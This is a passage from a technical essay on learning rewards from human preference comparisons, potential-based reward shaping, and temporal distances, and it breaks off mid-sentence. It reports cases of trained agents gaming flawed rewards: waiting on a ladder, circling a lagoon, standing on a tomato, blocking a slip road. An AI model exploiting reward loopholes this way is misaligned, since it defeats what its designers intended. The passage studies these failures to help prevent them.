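For the first part, they score an imagined future by how much its rewards exceed their long-run average. This total is a sum over the clip plus a remainder, V, that depends only on the clip's last state. For the second part, they compare clips that share a last state. One clip repeats a single step many times, and the other mixes the best and worst steps in some proportion. The proportion at which the person's preference flips shows where the repeated step's reward lies between the worst and the best. Any two reward functions that reproduce the choices must agree on this position for every step, so they can differ only by a scale factor and an added constant.

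The theorem holds even if the person's beliefs are false, but it does restrict them. In the future the person imagines, the long-run share of time spent in each state must not depend on how the clip ended. The theorem therefore doesn't cover someone who thinks a mistake could be permanent, for example that a robot could fall into a pit and never get out. The proof also uses clips that may be impossible to film, such as one in which the agent takes the treasure a hundred times in a row. Finally, the theorem doesn't determine the constant, which can do harm in tasks that end at the goal.

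Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a simulated grid of 5 by 5 cells. Two simulated people wanted a robot to reach the top right corner and stay there. That corner had a reward of 1, and every other cell had a reward of 0. One person knew that the grid had walls, while the other thought that it wrapped around and so placed a high value on the other corners too. Each chose between short clips of random movement according to the bootstrapped-return formula. The learner recovered the same reward function from both, although the two often made different choices.

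It took roughly 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1, on a scale from 0 for the lowest reward to 1 for the highest. Marklund and Van Roy had made this test harder by removing all pairs of clips that ended in the same state. Learning slowed considerably when they multiplied the first person's values by 2, 4 or 8, because the larger differences in value obscured differences in reward. Having all clips end in the same state sped up learning, and helped most when the values were large.

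Comparing clips that end in the same state is useful even to a designer who keeps the usual formula, because people's expectations about what happens next cancel out in their choices. If the clips also start in the same state and each action has only one possible outcome, all three models predict the same choices, so the designer doesn't need to know which one people follow. It is hard to find enough such pairs in a large environment, where two clips seldom end in exactly the same state.

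### What the remedy costs

Christiano and colleagues reported that each comparison took a person three to five seconds. At that rate, the 15,000 comparisons for a world of 25 cells would take between 12 and 21 hours. A neural network that generalises between similar states could need far fewer comparisons per state, but Marklund and Van Roy tested only models that store a separate number for each state.

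An error of 0.1 may also be too large, because an error of about 0.06 on the same scale at the instrumental state is enough to trap the agent in the three-state example with M = 20 and ε = 0.01. Marklund and colleagues warn that perfect separation may be too difficult.

The most serious gap is that the test used simulated people who followed the formula exactly. But Marklund and Van Roy also work out what happens when people judge differently. The table shows whether a learner with unlimited data ends up with a reward that matches people's goals.

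| People judge by | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage | Only if their beliefs are right | Only if their beliefs are right | Only if their beliefs are right |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is at least as good as the alternatives in every row. It does at least as well as partial return even when people ignore the future, because the learner can set V to 0 everywhere. Cumulative advantage fails in that case. Suppose that staying in a good state gives slightly less reward than leaving it, but leaving leads to a bad state with large penalties. People who judge by partial return will prefer the step that leaves, and a learner that treats this preference as a sign of higher advantage will learn that leaving is the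 best action.

The middle row is the worrying one because none of the three learners recovers the right goals from people who judge by cumulative advantage and have false beliefs. The fitted start weight of −0.53 in the study by Knox and colleagues suggests that real people may be partly like this. Marklund and Van Roy say that adding another term for the clip's first state would extend their model to people who judge by the change in prospects, but they haven't tested this.

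They also assume that the person's beliefs stay fixed. Someone who believes in wrap-around will presumably stop believing in it after watching a robot bump into the left edge, and their answers before and after that clip would then reflect different values. A designer could fit a single r with a separate V for each period or each person, but that would require still more comparisons.

### Options the person never had

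Comparisons of clips have a major advantage over observations of everyday behaviour because the learner has a record of the options. When people act for themselves, it has to guess what the options were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) examines what happens when that guess is wrong. In one example, a shopper notices only the expensive peanuts, because of their flashy packet, and buys them. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

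In the simplest version of the formula they use, the probability of a choice is

P(choice) = exp(reward of the choice) / Σ exp(reward of each available option)

The options listed in the denominator are an assumption about what the person could reach. In the house with the bricked-up passage, people go to the kitchen for biscuits worth 2. If the robot thinks the passage is open, the probability that a person chooses the kitchen is 0.03% if the treasure is worth 10 and 88% if it is worth 0. A single trip to the kitchen then favours a value of 0 over a value of 10 by about 2,600 to 1. If the robot knows about the bricks, the kitchen is the only option and has a probability of 1 whatever the treasure is worth, so the trip is no evidence about the treasure's value.

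Freedman and colleagues used four simulated grids containing lava and a goal to measure the loss when a robot is wrong about which routes a person can choose from. They gave the simulated person one random set of routes, had the robot assume another, and compared the robot with one that knew the real set. The median loss was zero in each class of error they tried, because the mistake usually wasn't large enough to change the robot's behaviour. The mean loss, however, was 0.23 when the robot's set included all the person's routes plus a better one that the person didn't have. It rose to 2.06, with a maximum loss of 24.7, when the robot's set included such a route but also left out some of the person's.

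Losses that large occur when the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants. Suppose a person has only two routes, both bad, and takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot doesn't know about the other bad route and imagines only routes that are shorter and have less lava than the chosen one. The person seems to have picked the worst option, so the robot concludes that they like lava and long journeys. If it had considered the other bad route, it would at least have learned that they dislike lava.

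Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that a robot should err towards assuming too many options. This makes a complete reversal less likely, but it doesn't help in the house, where the robot's mistake is to include a treasure that nobody could reach. The robot needs to know about the bricks to infer what people want from what they do, but that knowledge belongs in its list of the person's options, not in the reward.

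## When does adding distance or progress leave the best behaviour unchanged?

An agent rewarded only at the treasure has nothing to learn from until it reaches the treasure by chance, so designers often add a bonus for getting closer. As Grześ recounts in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2017), early experimenters rewarded agents for entering a promising area but didn't penalise them for leaving, so agents could collect more reward by entering it repeatedly. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a bonus that the agent gains on entering an area and loses on leaving it. Designers can use this bonus to add distance or progress to the reward without changing the best policy, but only if they follow the formula exactly.

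### The shaping theorem

The designer first picks a potential Φ (phi), which can be any function that gives each state a number. It might be the share of the task completed, minus the number of steps left, or a guess at the state's value. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives a bonus on top of the true reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the same discount factor as in the return. Over a run of n steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

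[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these cancel and only the first and last remain. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the last term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), shrinks to zero as the run goes on. The shaped return is therefore the true return minus Φ(s₀). The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the same. The same holds from any state, so every action-value in state s falls by Φ(s) and the ranking of the actions doesn't change.

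In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) compare this to physics, where the change in potential energy over a journey depends only on where it starts and ends, not the route. The proof uses no facts about the dynamics, so the result holds in every environment.

The best behaviour also stays the same when the potential is badly wrong. Suppose a designer mistakes the door for the best place in the house, and gives it a potential of 100 and everything else 0. With γ = 0.9, stepping away from the door subtracts 100, so fetching the treasure is worth 8.1 − 100 = −91.9. But waiting at the door subtracts 10 a step, which adds up to −100 after discounting. Fetching the treasure is still better by 8.1, as it is under the true reward.

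The potential can still speed up learning if it is good or slow it down if it is bad. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with this bonus makes the same updates as a learner that has no bonus but takes its initial action-values from the potential. Potential-based shaping is therefore consistent with Sutton and Barto's advice to put hints in the initial value estimate, even though it supplies them through the reward.

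*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the common belief that an agent going round in circles collects no bonus. Suppose the potential is minus the number of steps left, and γ = 0.99. An agent that stands still ten steps from the goal receives −9.9 + 10 = 0.1 at every step, which looks like a reward for doing nothing. If it waits forever, these bonuses add up to 10 after discounting. But the bonuses for walking to the goal and staying there also add up to 10, so the agent gains nothing by waiting.

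### Is any other bonus safe?

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated machine learning, restates. If a bonus doesn't have this form, then for some dynamics and some true reward, no policy that is best under the shaped reward is also best under the true one. Roughly, this is because a bonus without a potential must add up to different totals along two endless paths from the same state. If the agent has to choose between those paths, and the true reward slightly favours the one with the smaller bonus, the difference in bonus outweighs the difference in true reward and the agent takes the wrong path.

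The formula is therefore necessary for a designer who knows nothing about the dynamics. Jenner and colleagues show that it can still be necessary for a designer with partial knowledge. For example, a designer may know that the agent moves on a grid and cannot jump across it, but not where the walls are. The formula is still necessary as long as the agent might be able to choose between any two next states that are possible from the same place.

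A designer who knows the environment fully has more freedom. In the three-state example with M = 20 and ε = 0.01, the learned reward could contain up to 6% value without doing harm, even though the mixture doesn't have the required form. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task. A designer who uses a change without the required form is relying on having the dynamics right.

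A learned potential, such as a network that estimates progress, may keep changing while the agent trains. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), the guarantee extends to potentials that vary over time. The terms still cancel, as long as the number subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the one added when it arrived. If the potential rates actions as well as states, the term left over at the start depends on the agent's first action, so the agent has to correct for it when choosing what to do.

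### Episodes that stop

The leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) vanishes only if the run never stops, or if it ends in a state with a potential of 0. Grześ gives an example with two exits. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the episode stops as soon as the agent reaches an exit, the shaped rewards for the last step differ by

1,000γ − (100 + 10γ) = 990γ − 100

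apart from a term that is the same for both. The agent therefore takes the worthless exit whenever γ is above about 0.1.

The remedy is to set the potential to 0 in whichever state an episode stops. The last bonus is then −Φ(s), which removes the potential the agent has built up. Grześ had earlier proposed cancelling the last bonus, but that does not solve the problem, because the potential of the second-to-last state then stays in the sum. The rule also applies when a time limit ends the episode. The state in which time runs out needs a potential of 0 in that episode, but can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

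This condition also explains why adding 5 to every step did harm in the house. A constant bonus is potential-based if the run never ends. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of −50 everywhere, the bonus is −45 + 50 = 5 at each step. If the episode ends after the treasure, the potential at the end should be 0, which makes the last bonus 50 instead of 5. Fetching the treasure is then worth 58.1 and waiting at the door is worth 50, so the difference is again 8.1.

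For a progress bonus, the rule seems perverse because it takes back the agent's bonus just as the agent completes the task. A designer may prefer to leave the final potential at 1. If only successful episodes end with that potential, this adds an extra reward for success, which may well be what the designer wants. But that reward is then part of the objective, and the theorem no longer guarantees that it leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

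### Leaving out the γ

A natural way to reward progress is to pay the plain difference, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, a paper on reward models for robots, work out what this does to a discounted return. The plain difference is the correct bonus plus an extra payment:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

Over an endless run the part in brackets adds up to −Φ(s₀), as before. The whole return is therefore

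−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) × [Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The first term is constant, but the second depends on the policy. At γ = 0.99, the second term adds a reward of 1% of the agent's current progress at every step, which favours spending time in states where progress is high.

Tan and colleagues overgeneralise when they conclude that the agent will quickly reach a high-progress state and stay there instead of completing the task. If the agent can finish safely, and finished work counts as progress of 1 from then on, finishing earns more than stopping at 0.9. Stopping can earn more when an attempt to finish puts existing progress at risk.

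Suppose a robot holds a plug just outside a socket, at progress 0.9. The discount factor is 0.99 and the plain difference in progress is the only reward. The robot can hold still for ever or try to push the plug in. A try succeeds half the time, which raises progress to 1 and ends the task. If it fails, the plug falls and progress drops to 0. Twenty steps later the robot has the plug back in position, and the lost 0.9 returns in one jump. The expected reward from one try, including the recovery, is

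0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (−0.9 + 0.99²⁰ × 0.9) ≈ −0.032

The robot loses 0.9 at once and gets the same 0.9 back later, when discounting has reduced it to 0.74. If W is the value of trying until the plug goes in, then

W = −0.032 + 0.5 × 0.99²¹ × W, so W ≈ −0.05

Holding still is worth 0, so the best policy is never to try. With an objective that gives a reward of 1 only for completion, the expected reward from a try is 0.5 instead of −0.032. Trying is then worth about 0.84, while holding still remains worth 0.

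The plain difference would favour trying if the robot could recover from a drop within 11 steps, or if it succeeded in more than 62% of its tries. Without discounting, trying would always be worth 0.1, because the robot would get back everything it lost. So the plain difference does the most harm on slow, delicate tasks where a mistake undoes a lot of work.

Adding a separate reward for completion can solve the problem, but the size needed depends on the dynamics. In this example, anything above 0.064 is enough. If the robot could never pick the plug up again, the completion reward would have to exceed 0.8.

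Restoring the γ removes this threshold, but the robot then needs a completion reward. With the correct bonus alone, and a potential of 0 at the end, trying and holding still are both worth −0.9. A bonus that never changes which policy is best can't specify the task, so Tan and colleagues add theirs to the environment's own reward when they train robots.

### The optimal advantage is a shaped reward

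Ng, Harada and Russell suggested that V\*, the value of each state under the best policy, would make a particularly good potential. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, show that the shaped reward is then the optimal advantage. Averaged over the states an action may lead to, it is

r(s, a) + γ × expected V\*(s′) − V\*(s) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s) = A\*(s, a)

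By the shaping theorem, an agent that treats the exact optimal advantage as its reward has the same best policies as before.

Knox and colleagues also prove this directly. Since no action has an advantage above 0, no policy can collect a total reward above 0, and a policy collects exactly 0 only if it always takes a best action. This is true whatever discount factor the agent then uses. The agent doesn't need to look ahead, because it can find the best action by comparing immediate rewards.

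The optimal advantage contains as much information about reachability as value does, but the two have very different effects when used as rewards. The table compares them for an agent in the passage next to the treasure, with γ = 0.9. The values are 9 for the passage, 10 for the treasure and 0 after the episode ends.

| Reward the agent trains on | Waiting in the passage for ever | Fetching the treasure | Agent's choice |
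|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 9 | Fetch |
| True reward + γV\*(s′) − V\*(s), the optimal advantage | −9 | 0 | Fetch |
| True reward + V\*(s′) − V\*(s), without the γ | 0 | 1 | Fetch |
| V\* itself | 90 | 18 | Wait |

The optimal advantage preserves the true difference of 9 between the two choices. Dropping γ shrinks the difference to 1, so a fairly small risk on the way to the treasure would be enough to keep the agent in the passage. When V\* itself is the reward, the agent waits even though every value is correct. The advantage avoids this because it subtracts the value of the agent's current state, so staying in a good state gives no reward.

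*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) also uses value as an ideal potential. It trains a program to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The potential would rise along correct steps and collapse at the first error. Because the true value is unknown, the paper uses this construction only as a guide to what good step rewards look like and doesn't claim that they preserve the best policy. The best policy would still be guaranteed to stay the same if the potential were merely inaccurate, but not if the step rewards resembled differences in potential without coming from any single potential.

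### Using an inexact advantage as the reward

If people judge clips by regret, as the van game suggests they partly do, the usual formula produces an estimate of the optimal advantage, which the engineers then use as a reward. Knox and colleagues studied the effects of errors in that estimate.

The errors that matter most raise or lower the scores of all the actions in a state together. In the passage example, now with γ = 0.99, walking on has an advantage of 0 and waiting has an advantage of −0.099. If the network overrates both by 0.11, about 1% of the treasure's reward, walking on scores 0.11 and waiting scores 0.011, so an agent that picks the higher score still walks on. But an agent that treats these scores as rewards can collect 0.011 × 100 = 1.1 by waiting for ever, against 0.11 for walking on, so it stays in the passage.

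Errors in the other direction can make agents end episodes too early. For a robot that should patrol a building for ever, patrolling might have an advantage of 0 and leaving through an exit, which ends the episode, an advantage of −0.5. If the network's estimates are both 0.01 too low, the total is −1 for patrolling but only −0.51 for leaving, so the robot leaves.

Knox and colleagues explain this effect using loops, which are paths that return to their starting state. Without discounting, if any loop has a total learned reward above 0, the agent will never end the episode because it can keep repeating that loop. If every loop has a total below 0, the agent will end the episode to avoid further losses, even when it should continue.

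They tested this on 90 grids of at most ten cells. In 60 of them the best policy was to reach an end, and in the other 30 it was to keep moving for ever. They generated 10, 100 or 1,000 simulated preferences from the regret formula, with and without noise, and a learner estimated the advantage from them. They then compared an agent that always took the action with the highest estimated advantage against one that treated the estimates as rewards and found the best policy for them. The two performed equally well in 1,005 of the 1,080 runs. In 73 of the other 75, the best loop's total correctly predicted which agent did better, and in the last two both agents were close to the best possible.

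In most runs, treating the advantage as a reward made no difference. But Knox and colleagues could not explain what determines whether the best loop's total is above or below 0, so a designer can't tell in advance which way an agent will be biased.

Part of the problem is the constant that comparisons of equally long clips leave undetermined. Knox and colleagues partly fixed this by including clips that continue past the end of an episode, with a reward of 0 for each extra step. In 30 larger random grids, with clips of three moves, this brought the highest estimated advantage in each state closer to 0, where it should be, though not all the way. Agents that treated the estimates as rewards performed poorly without these clips and much better with them. In the paper's conference version, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) note that such clips are rarely included, and that treating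 the advantage as a reward works in tasks of varying length only if the data includes them.

In 90 small grids, the researchers also subtracted the highest estimate in each state from all the estimates there, so that the highest became exactly 0. The two agents then performed identically. The researchers advise against this in practice because it could change the best policy if people had actually judged by partial return.

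Mistaking the advantage for a reward can also help an agent learn faster. In 100 random grids, a standard learning method found good policies faster with the exact advantage as its reward than with the true reward. It was also faster with an advantage estimated from 100,000 noiseless preferences. This fits Christiano and colleagues' suggestion that human feedback may supply a better-shaped reward. An agent that took the action with the highest estimated advantage did better still, because it needed no further learning.

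All the preferences in these experiments came from the regret formula, so the results don't cover people who judge by bootstrapped return. A reward model trained on those people's preferences with the usual formula can learn value itself. The results also depend on what the reward model takes as input. Walking on and waiting at the door have different advantages, so a model that scores only the current state can't represent those advantages. It can store people's expectations only as a score for being at the door.

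## Which trained agents have settled for an easier outcome?

Researchers have recorded agents settling for an easier outcome since at least 1998, but only a few of these cases happened because value from human judgements got into the reward. More often, somebody wrote a bad reward by hand, or a reward model generalized incorrectly from accurate labels. Potential-based shaping would have prevented only some of these failures.

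### The ladder and the window

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine video games. Their reward model took the last four screen images as input but not the agent's action, so it mostly scored where the agent was. It learned from comparisons of 25-step clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. In most experiments, a computer made these comparisons using the game's score, up to 6,800 per run. The agents began by imitating an expert's recorded games.

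While new comparisons kept arriving, agents did not exploit the reward model for long. But when Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch, the learned reward rose while the game score collapsed in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Hero. Marklund and colleagues describe two of these agents. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to use a ladder to get to a key, but it stayed at the top rung. In Private Eye, it should have jumped to a window to catch a suspect, but it kept moving left and right underneath.

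The table gives average scores for agents whose reward models kept learning. Ibarz and colleagues plot the scores for agents with frozen reward models but don't list the numbers. They describe those scores as much worse in the first three games.

| Game | Expert's recorded games | Agent trained on learned reward | Agent trained on the game's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
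| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Marklund and colleagues present the ladder as a case of conflation, since the learned reward gives credit for a promising place. But that credit probably didn't come from anyone's expectations. The frozen models came from the best of several runs, and Ibarz and colleagues had only one run per game with human labels, so a computer must have supplied the comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues blame imprecise timing. A comparison shows that a clip with the key beats a clip without it, but not which of the 25 steps earned the points. If the agent is on the ladder just before it gets the key, the reward model can assign reward to the ladder and still predict the labels well. Clips of an agent waiting on the ladder would expose the mistake, but an agent that always goes on to the key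 never produces any.

A small error in the learned reward is enough to make the agent wait on the ladder forever. Ibarz and colleagues used a discount factor of γ = 0.99, so waiting forever is worth 100 times the reward for a single step. The agent therefore waits if each step on the ladder scores more than a hundredth of what it can expect from going on. If the network spread the key's reward evenly over a clip, each step would get a twenty-fifth of that reward.

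Some value may also have come from labels that Ibarz and colleagues generated automatically. They made up to 1,000 of these by preferring a clip of the expert to an early clip of the agent, whether or not either clip scored any points. Such labels give credit to any place that experts pass through. They improved results in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Hero, the same three games in which the frozen models failed. Points are also hardest to find in those games, so the overlap could be a coincidence.

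The agent in Private Eye sometimes did jump at the suspect but missed. Marklund and colleagues call this separate from conflation, because the reward model seems to score almost catching the suspect as a success. That mistake is about what has just happened, so a reward model with no information about the future could make it too. Points are so rare in Private Eye that few comparisons could have trained the network to distinguish a catch from a near miss.

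Potential-based shaping would not correct a false success, because the error is in the reward itself. If the learned score had been used only as a shaping potential, though, the agent would have gained nothing by waiting at the top of the ladder. It would also have gained nothing by fetching the key, so it would have needed a separate reward for that, and the experiment assumed that none was available.

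In Seaquest, the agent settled for staying below and shooting enemies instead of bringing divers up to the surface, because its reward model got the sizes of the rewards wrong. This happened even though the reward model was still learning. Comparisons show which clip is better but not by how much, and according to Ibarz and colleagues, the agent's training comparisons failed to capture how much more a rescue was worth. The researchers had also replaced the end of each game with a small penalty, which the extra shooting time made up for.

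### When people made the comparisons

The runs with human labels provide better evidence of leaked value. Ibarz and colleagues told the contractors who made the comparisons to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors still marked down clips in which the agent died, although dying costs no points, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so it was sometimes worth dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. Ibarz and colleagues say that this created "reward pits", which trapped agents in repetitive and fruitless behaviour.

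Staying alive, hitting the ball and exploring are useful mainly because of what they lead to, so these reward models learned value from human judgements. Adding new labels about every six hours during training didn't solve the problem. Further labelling can correct a reward model if the labeller dislikes what the agent is doing, but these labellers approved of the intermediate steps.

The evidence is thin because there was only one run per game. Between 5% and 10% of the labels were also simply mistakes, which are especially harmful in Montezuma's Revenge. In a fourth game, Beamrider, human labels worked better than the computer's, and Ibarz and colleagues think this was probably because people had the same habit of rewarding promising steps.

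### A bicycle and a boat

Two older cases involve no learned reward at all. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. (Marklund and colleagues say that it circled the goal, but Randløv and Alstrøm describe circles around the starting point.)

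Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace some well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that don't come from a potential. Klassen (2016), in a lecture on that paper with the same title, reduces the bicycle example to a track of four positions with the goal at the end. Each move earns −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move forward. Moving forward once and back once then earns 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting, an agent that repeats the two moves forever collects more than it would by reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every move back, the two moves together earn 2 − 4 = −2, the same as with no bonus.

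The harm done by the one-sided bonus depends on how far ahead the agent looks. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, going back and forth forever is worth about 51 and riding to the goal is worth about 103, so the agent rides to the goal. Going back and forth is better only if γ is above about 0.995.

The bonus in the bicycle task contained something like value, because positions nearer the goal are worth more. But the agent circled because it could collect the bonus repeatedly. Potential-based shaping would have prevented this.

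The boat in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) is a harder case to diagnose. An agent played the racing game CoastRunners with the game's score as its reward. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and the game doesn't directly reward them for finishing the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% more than human players on average.

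DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it wasn't potential-based. But a shaping reward is added to a true reward, and according to OpenAI, the score didn't directly reward finishing the race. Making the target points potential-based would have removed the reason to circle, but it would also have left the agent little reason to do anything else. The agent needed a reward for finishing. The designers could then have added a shaping reward with progress round the course as its potential.

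It is also doubtful that the score contained value. Marklund and colleagues count the targets as intermediate goals, which makes sense when a boat hits them on its way round the course. In the lagoon, though, hitting a target brings the boat no closer to the finish. The researchers had assumed that a high score would reflect good racing, but the boat in the lagoon scored highly without racing well.

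### Standing on a tomato

In a recent example from a toy environment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained an agent that stayed at one tomato. In many of the comparisons used to train its reward model, the better run was the one that visited more tomato squares, so a rule that counts every entry into a tomato square fits those comparisons well.

A reward model could also make this mistake because its input leaves out history. If the input gives the agent's position but not which tomatoes it has already watered, the model can't distinguish a first visit from a tenth, however much data it is trained on. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead blame the comparisons. The agent's results got worse and then better again as more comparisons came in. Faulty data explains this more easily than a missing input, which would cause trouble in every round.

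Using the learned score as a potential would have stopped the agent from gaining reward by staying put, but, as with the ladder, it would also have removed the reward for doing the job.

### Repairing a written reward

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), in which a person writes a reward, however flawed, and comparisons then correct it. An agent first trains on the written reward. People compare its runs with those of a reference policy, which might be an existing policy or a simple set of rules. A neural network then learns a correction g for each step. The agent retrains on the written reward plus g, and the cycle repeats.

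Let g(run) be the discounted total of the corrections in a run. Training lowers the sum of three terms:

1. the usual penalty for failing to predict people's choices;
2. λ₁ × the average of g(run 1)² + g(run 2)², over pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly;
3. λ₂ × the average of g(preferred run)², over pairs that it ranks wrongly.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as the repair goes on. The second term discourages changes where the written reward was right. The network can correct a wrong ranking by raising the preferred run's reward or lowering the rejected run's. The third term penalises changes to the preferred run's reward, which steers the network towards lowering the rejected run's.

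In the tomato grid, the written reward counts first visits correctly but also rewards the agent for standing at a sprinkler, from which the tomatoes look watered. An agent trained on it goes to the sprinkler and stays there. The reference policy waters only three tomatoes, but that is usually better than staying at the sprinkler, so the comparisons lower the sprinkler's reward. Watering all the tomatoes then earns the most reward. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left out the second and third terms, the correction raised the reward for the reference policy's three tomatoes, and the agent didn't explore the others.

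Each round in this grid used 361 comparisons. After two rounds, PBRR performed much better than every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, and came close to the best possible performance. But PBRR had an advantage because the written reward already distinguished first visits from later ones, so it never had to learn the distinction that the other reward model failed to learn. When the researchers replaced the written reward with a random neural network, PBRR no longer came close to the best policy.

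The method can also leave an agent with a worse outcome than it could have reached. If the agent's current policy beats the reference policy, the comparisons agree with the reward and the second term discourages further changes, even when a better policy exists. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove only that the version they tested yields a policy at least as good as the reference policy once the agent's policy stops changing. The proof assumes error-free preferences based on regret, but the experiments used noisy preferences based on total reward.

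### Lockdowns, insulin and traffic

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested PBRR in three much larger simulators, each with a written reward that leads to a bad policy:

| Task | What the written reward gets wrong | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps restrictions high even when infections are low |
| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health |
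| Steering self-driving cars as they join a motorway | Measures average speed instead of journey time | Blocks the slip road so that traffic already on the motorway moves fast |

The traffic agent is the clearest example of settling for an easier outcome, since keeping cars off a road is a simple way to keep the road fast. All three failures occur because the written rewards measure the wrong thing or leave something out, not because they confuse reward with value. Potential-based shaping would preserve these mistakes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that reward models learned from scratch in these simulators do confuse means with ends, as in the tomato grid, but they examined the learned behaviour closely only in the grid.

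PBRR ended up better than the reference policy in all three simulators. It beat every alternative by a statistically significant margin in at least one round of the pandemic and insulin tasks, but in traffic it only matched learning from scratch early on. Each round took 1,521 comparisons for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic. A computer made all the comparisons because paying experts would have cost too much.

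The repaired rewards mostly still worked when the researchers trained new agents on them, but in the insulin task, training for much longer than during the repair eventually made the results worse. The frozen Atari models had a similar weakness, because comparisons can correct a reward only for behaviour that agents have already shown, and further training can lead to behaviour that nobody has compared.

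## What does a temporal distance measure, and what does it leave out?

Rewarding an agent for progress requires a measure of how far it still has to go, and straight-line distance is often a poor one. Suppose a treasure lies two cells to the right of an agent on a grid, with a wall in between. Walking around the wall takes 12 steps: five up, two across and five down. If the reward at each step is minus the straight-line distance to the treasure, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, standing still earns −2 a step, for a discounted total of −20. Walking around the wall earns about −24, because the agent first has to move away from the treasure, so the agent stays where it is. If the reward is instead minus the number of steps left, standing still earns −120 and walking around the wall earns about −55, so the agent goes.

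A temporal distance is the number of steps it takes to get from one place to another, so it takes walls into account. *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared learned measures of closeness in a spiral maze, using 100 random runs of 50 steps each. The straight-line distance between a network's internal descriptions of two places varied erratically along the spiral. The estimated chance that two places lie within a few steps of each other worked for nearby places but barely differed between distant ones. The learned temporal distance grew steadily along the spiral, as the true distance does.

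### Goals and shortest routes

Most work on temporal distances belongs to goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, which trains a single policy to reach many goals. The policy takes the current state and the goal as inputs. *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which the agent receives a penalty for every move until it reaches the goal. If the penalty is always 1 and the outcome of every move is certain, the value of a state under the best policy is minus the smallest number of steps to the goal, much as in the golf example.

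Write d(s, g) for that smallest number of steps from s to g. It is never negative, and it is zero when the agent is already at the goal. It also obeys the triangle inequality,

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

because going through a waypoint w is one of the routes from s to g, and the shortest route can't be longer than that one. But the way there and the way back may differ. In one of the test environments of Steccanella, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Minimum Action Distance*, the agent can pick up a key but never drop it, so no route leads back to a state without the key. A distance with these properties is a quasimetric.

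Wang and colleagues also prove the converse, that every quasimetric is the negative of the optimal value function of some environment. Values for a single fixed goal have no such structure and can form any pattern. The structure also does not generally hold for suboptimal policies. For example, an agent might walk straight to the door when told to go there, and straight from the door to the treasure when told to fetch it, but wander for an hour when told at the start to fetch the treasure. The whole trip then takes longer than the two halves combined.

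### Pulling states apart

Wang and colleagues' method, quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL), learns d from recorded moves. It relies on a neural network whose design guarantees the triangle inequality whatever numbers the network learns. Training then solves

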